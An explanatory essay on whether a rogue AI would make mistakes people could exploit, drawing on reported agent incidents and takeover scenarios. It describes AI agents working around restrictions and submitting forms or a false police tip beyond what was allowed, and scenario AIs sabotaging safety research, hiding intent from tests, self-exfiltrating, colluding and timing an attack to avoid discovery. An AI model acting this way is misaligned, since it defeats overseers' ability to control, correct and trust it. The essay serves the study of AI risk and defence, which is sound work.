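The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. In The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police call the two-month delay "unacceptable" but don't explain why the tip went to spam. The filter made the mistake harmless, which nobody had predicted, but it also hid the mistake.

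It is doubtful that the tip was the kind of error humans could exploit. The model was supposed to perform a task that suited the page, and it did. The same is true of much else in the October report. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In one such case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

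Persistence makes an agent harder to stop, but opponents can also plan around it. If an agent reliably looks for a way around each obstacle, defenders could leave open the route they want it to take, as people who build decoys do, though nobody did so in these incidents.

### Which of the four conditions held

The table applies the four conditions for an exploit to each case.

| Case | Error exists | Opponents could find it | They could bring it about | Machine did not correct it first |
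|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines and the robot | Yes | Yes, within a day | Yes | Yes |
| Claudius and the bad deals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one case even after a warning |
| Vendo's lost orders | Yes | Yes | Probably, with enough requests | No, it recovered in time |
| Luna's forgotten policy | Yes | Probably, if they worked there | Nobody tried | Yes, for months |
| Claudius's imaginary meetings | Yes | Only once they had begun | No | No, it recovered in about a day |
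| Invented results in the espionage campaign | Yes | Mostly not | Nobody tried | Yes, but the hackers checked its claims |
| Break-ins during security tests | Yes, a false belief | The victims did not | The testers did, by accident | Only in part, since one model stopped itself |
| False police tip | Doubtful | The police did not | Nobody tried | Yes, until Anthropic stopped the process |

All four conditions clearly held only for the robot and for Claudius's bad deals. In both cases, people could approach the machine freely and lost nothing if they failed. If each of 70 journalists had an independent 5% chance of finding a trick that works, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%, and one success is enough to make the snacks free for everyone. A rogue AI would not have to keep talking to them. Long's Soviet story took more than 140 messages, and an agent that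 stopped reading after ten would have been safe from it.

### What the record leaves out

None of these systems was fighting for its survival. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop agents' problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A rogue AI built on a similar model might keep some of this habit, but it would have much more reason to distrust documents people gave it. Anthropic also gave Claudius no special defences against manipulation for the second phase, and the head of its testing team told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones the company sells.

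The closest thing to a test with the agent's existence at stake was a Fortune employee's request that Vendo terminate itself and hand control to a human. Vendo refused, but it also refused to buy edible insects, which had no bearing on its survival, so its refusal to terminate itself is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

The record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, which biases it in two ways. It makes AI mistakes look easier to find than they are, because it contains only the ones somebody found. It may also understate how often AI agents' attacks fail because of their own mistakes, since the intended victim may never learn that there was an attack. Most of the recent cases come from Anthropic, which searched its own records and published what it found, so they don't show that Claude makes more mistakes than its competitors.

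Developers also repair the flaws they know about. After the police tip, Anthropic built tools to detect and block such actions automatically and began changing how it trains its models. The repairs have been incomplete so far. The version of Claudius that had mostly stopped giving unwise discounts still accepted forged board minutes.

The typical mistake in the shops seems to have shifted between 2025 and 2026 from believing customers to losing track of things over long or busy periods, though the shops differ too much to be sure. This newer weakness may not last either, because Anthropic was already reporting in 2025 that models were rapidly getting better at handling long stretches of text. Flooding a future system with demands therefore might not defeat it.

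## What takeover scenarios and response studies assume about the AI's mistakes

The agents that ran shops and security tests weren't trying to take control of anything. The only sources on an AI that is trying to are written scenarios and a few studies of how governments could respond. Scenarios don't prove that something will happen, but they usually include reasons for expecting each step to work, so readers can identify the assumptions about the AI's mistakes and compare them with real events.

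### What the AI gets wrong in each story

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the most confident that humanity would lose. Its chapter "We'd Lose" discusses how an AI inside a computer could beat humanity in a fight, and the chapter's online supplement calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligence "a dicey affair". According to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), the main reasons are that a superintelligence could use science that people don't yet have, think thousands of times faster than they do and copy itself within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

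The comparison holds even if the modern army makes mistakes. Its soldiers may get lost or shell the wrong hill, and the cavalry may even see this happen, but it still can't get close enough to benefit. If the gap in strength is that wide, it hardly matters whether the AI makes predictable errors.

The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which is much weaker at the start. Sable gets past its safety restrictions, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It then gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after that. Sable leaves traces. It thinks in a new language that its developers can't read, but they carry on. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers.

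*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives people a better chance. A company's AI, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. It deliberately does poor work on research that would help people control AI, and this gives it away. When the safety team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do some of this research better, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly.

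The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4, whose successor eventually helps wipe out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, researchers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so the copies have to communicate in English. The researchers find proof of the deception and shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's giveaway comes close to meeting all four conditions for an exploit. The safety team finds it and can reproduce it at will because the company runs the copies. Agent-4 can't easily correct it without access to its own code. All of this is also true in the ending where humanity dies. The endings differ because people make different decisions after finding the mistake.

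Kokotajlo has since changed the dates more than the mechanism. By late 2025 he had pushed his own estimate back to about 2030. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". An earlier date would leave defenders less time to find a system's weaknesses, though it isn't evidence about whether those weaknesses exist.

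### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

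10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for one year. These copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. They could also earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

In Karnofsky's takeover scenario, people notice some of the AIs' mistakes. He expects scattered incidents in which a system is caught stealing or lying, partly because of bugs. But people keep using AI, and the other copies mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to act together.

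If each of the 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of being caught in a given year, people would catch about 300 of them that year. A plan that required every copy to stay hidden would fail, so the AIs' success would depend on people treating the 300 cases as separate faults. A single copy that revealed the whole plan would help defenders more than all the other caught copies.

The table places each scenario roughly on the capability scale.

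| Scenario | The AI's level | Its mistake | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We'd Lose" | Strongly superhuman | None that would matter | They have no time to use one |
| Sable | Superhuman at first, strongly superhuman later | Leaves signs of what it is doing | They misread them |
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Superhuman at AI research | Reveals that it is sabotaging its work | They understand but carry on |
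| *AI 2027*, second ending | The same | The same | They shut it down |
| Karnofsky's copies | Par-human or high-human | Some copies get caught | They treat each case separately |

Only the first row comes close to the argument that a capable enough agent makes no errors humans can predict. In the other rows, the AI makes errors that people could have exploited, and it wins only because they fail to.

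### Whether the AI's victory follows or is assumed

Kraus objects that the story is set up so that Sable succeeds. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly, and the world has no meaningful regulation of AI. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic even in 2025, and even less plausible in a world that has had time to adjust to systems like Sable.

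Events in 2026 support part of this objection. When its story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and Mother Jones covered the announcement by one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians, who credited Claude. By the time AI reached Sable's level of mathematics, outside researchers were examining Anthropic's risk assessments and many people were openly alarmed about AI.

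But the story may be right that people would fail to recognise an attack. In the real break-ins during security tests, none of the affected organisations noticed before Anthropic contacted them. In *Infinite Potential*, the research organisation RAND described a crisis exercise in which participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. Defenders who thought they were fighting a foreign government could hardly exploit a rogue AI's weaknesses.

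A plan with many steps is fragile for an AI too. If Sable's plan had six steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would have the same 26% chance of working as the heroes' plan in *The Final Reckoning*. If Sable could retry each failed step once without penalty, its chance of completing a step would rise to 96%, and its chance of completing all six to about 78%. Sable's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether people notice the first failure and make a second attempt harder.

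Kraus suggests that developers treat unreadable reasoning as a warning, protect their models' weights better and have cheap language models continuously check what a more capable system writes, and that laboratories tighten their security. Almost all of these measures would correct people's own mistakes, and none requires finding a special flaw in Sable.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the plot is only an example, and that blocking one route won't stop a system that can find others. That is a reasonable answer for a superintelligence with plenty of time and resources, but a weaker one for Sable early in the story, when it still needs its developers' computers and other people's laboratories. Kraus also doubts that even a very clever machine could quickly invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories. Intelligence helps it choose better experiments, but it may still have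 to run some and wait for the results.

### Fighting the hardware

A government facing a rogue AI that had already spread around the world might have no time to study its mind. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He chose methods that could in theory work worldwide, so he left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, along with attempts to persuade or deter the AI.

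The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. This option doesn't depend on an error in the AI's reasoning, because even an AI that reasons perfectly needs working computers.

The pulse might still fail to destroy them. A windowless building with metal walls can cut the strength of the field inside to a tenth. One explosion would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even 10% of the world's land would take

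(150,000,000 × 0.10) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other countries might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The electromagnetic pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting, while the AI recovered from backups or used shielded robots.

Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading further and cut its copies off from one another, though it would leave the AI's computers intact. Vermeer describes two attacks on the systems that direct internet traffic and a third on the physical connections.

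- **Routes.** Large networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the biggest all withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of them, including many abroad, and the AI might set up other routes through smaller networks.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates the name of a website into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
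- **Connections.** Physically disconnecting the largest exchange points and undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. It would not stop all of it, because the world has more than a thousand exchange points, about 600 cables, and many private and satellite links.

Attacking domain names works only if the AI depends on them as people do. People use names because long numbers are hard to remember, but a computer can store the numeric addresses and connect directly. Vermeer considers it particularly unrealistic to assume that a capable AI couldn't do this. That assumption, like the idea that love would confuse a machine, attributes a human limitation to the AI.

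The last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Only this option clearly depends on the AI having made a mistake, because Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI has left security holes in the computers it controls. An AI skilled enough to break into those computers would know that others could do the same, and might repair the holes after getting in.

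The hunter would have to be independent enough to beat the rogue AI but remain under human control, and it may be impossible to do both. Even so, Vermeer thinks the specialised tools are more likely to work than the other options. He concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together before a crisis.

People could also protect infrastructure in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect critical systems even from a superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would also help against an AI that obeyed a criminal. Defenders could use them without predicting the attacker's mistakes, though they would have to find their own before the attacker did.

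### Relying on the AI to be caught

The assessment of present-day systems does rely, in a loose sense, on those systems making mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions is low. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing.

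METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

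This is quite different from knowing an exploit, because nobody has to predict which error a model will make. The model only has to be likely to make one before it does serious damage, and somebody has to be watching. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

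A safeguard that relies on an AI's limited ability weakens as the AI improves. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October.

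It is uncertain how long the safeguard will last. *Mother Jones* reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind METR's conclusions. A July assessment is still a poor guide to a model that finished training in October. The *Risk Report* itself lists the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow.

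### Copies, speed and learning

Two equally capable rogue AIs could differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to an exploit, partly because one might have more copies than the other. If all the copies share a flaw, defenders who find it can use it against every one of them, much as Monchi stops one robot after another in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*. But if the exploit fails against 1% of 300 million copies, 3 million resistant copies remain.

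The faster an AI thinks, the harder it is to exploit a flaw before the AI corrects it. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster than people could do almost three years' worth of thinking while they spent one day preparing a defence. The extra time would help enormously if the AI knew where to look, but not much if it never suspected the flaw. KataGo, for example, searched for hours without seeing that its ring of stones was in danger. Speed also matters less when the AI has to wait for a delivery, a laboratory result or a human ally to wake up.

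Defenders who have a copy of the AI can look for its flaws before a conflict. In the Sable story, the developers would still have the original model after its weights were stolen, so they could test it for weaknesses that the stolen copy probably shares. But they don't know that the stolen copy exists, and their tests would become less informative about it as it improved itself.

A copy might also behave differently in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested can hide a bad intention fairly easily, but would find it harder to hide a flaw it doesn't know about. Tests on a copy should therefore be more useful for finding exploits than for checking whether the system is loyal.

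What the AI can learn from a failed attempt also matters. If one copy walks into a trap and warns the others, the trap may never work again. If it can't warn them, the same trap can work on the next copy, and a large population of AIs becomes as exploitable as KataGo, which didn't learn between games. An internet shutdown could therefore keep the copies from warning one another, as well as stop the AI from spreading. But Vermeer points out that people would also have to coordinate without the internet.

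### Using AI to find the flaws

No one noticed KataGo's weakness to the ring attack until a second program found it, and defenders against a rogue AI would probably need similar help. They might have far more computing power than the rogue system. Vermeer notes that the rogue system might have to find processing power on hijacked machines, while a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose both sides search for the same flaw, the defenders to exploit it and the rogue AI to repair it. Each side's chance of finding it in any short period is proportional to its computing power, and neither has a head start. Defenders with ten times as much computing power find the flaw first with probability

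10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

With equal computing power, the defenders find the rogue AI's mistake first only half the time, and they must then exploit it before the AI fixes it. If the rogue AI has become better than the defenders' AI at finding mistakes, having more hardware may not help the defenders much.

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about asking AI to help make a superintelligence safe, which is a task closely related to finding flaws to exploit. Kraus reports their argument that seeing a problem is different from fixing it, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Both objections are weaker when the aim is to exploit a flaw. An attacker doesn't have to fix the flaw, and people can test an exploit on a copy of the AI even if they don't understand why it works. Pelrine understood the ring attack, but the program that discovered it only had to win games.

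Their third objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI clever enough to find the flaws might not be trustworthy. Karnofsky imagines rogue AIs coordinating with the systems people are using against them. A dishonest helper could report harmless flaws and hide the serious ones, and the defenders might never find out. Even an honest helper could miss a flaw if it was built on the same model as the rogue AI and shared its blind spots, as Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's.

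Kraus thinks aligning the helpers could be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. That seems right for the narrow job of searching for exploits. Defenders could use several unrelated models, plant known flaws in a test system, and see which helpers report them. A helper might still behave well on the planted flaws and badly on the real one, but it would have to guess which flaws were planted.

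### When the AI decides to act

A rogue AI can also wait to act until its weaknesses no longer matter. Karnofsky compares the AIs he imagines to a population on the verge of revolution, which mostly avoids small, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time.

If a rogue AI waits to act, people may discover it, retrain it or replace it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a system called LLM-X that secretly starts sending copies of itself across the internet during a research project. Its developers find out, several employees tell the public, and commentators declare that humanity is at war. Because LLM-X is only at human level, it is far from certain to win, so acting this early would make sense only if waiting looked worse.

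Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning if it acts this month, *g* the amount by which that chance grows each month, and *h* the monthly risk that people find and stop it. Waiting another month is worthwhile if

(1 − *h*)(*p* + *g*) > *p*

Suppose the AI starts with a 10% chance of winning, gains two percentage points a month and gets only one attempt. The results below assume it knows these numbers and chooses the best moment.

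| Monthly risk of discovery | Acts when its chance of winning reaches | Wins | Attacks and fails | Found before it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100%, after 45 months | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 5% | 38%, after 14 months | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| 10% | 18%, after 4 months | 12% | 54% | 34% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better monitoring can make the AI attack sooner and with worse odds, so that people see more failed attacks and lose less often. In the second row, the AI reasons perfectly, but most of its attacks still fail. People could benefit from such a failure even though the AI made no mistake in deciding when to attack.

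An AI that misjudges its chance of winning does worse. If it has a 5% risk of being discovered each month and overestimates its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it attacks after four months, when its true chance is 18%. Its overall chance of victory falls from 19% to 15%, and the chance of a failed attack rises from 30% to 67%. An AI that underestimates its chance by the same amount waits for 24 months, and people discover it before it attacks about 71% of the time.

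Rapid progress in AI, like a higher risk of discovery, could lead a rogue AI to act while it still has weaknesses that people can exploit. A system whose developers will replace it within months has less time to prepare, and may fear that its successor will have different aims. But the same progress would leave people little time to respond before a stronger system arrived. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration that METR measured several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

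A failed attack is useful only if people change what they do afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, while Kraus replies that it would take a separate book to argue that humanity responds badly to shocks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in response to the hacking incidents of 2026, and that several rival companies supported it, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

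Developers have good reason to retrain or retire every system they catch misbehaving, but doing so removes the reckless systems first. The remaining systems may be safe, or they may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Developers could more easily tell which if they kept copies of the systems they caught and studied how each attempt went wrong, instead of only training the next model not to repeat it.
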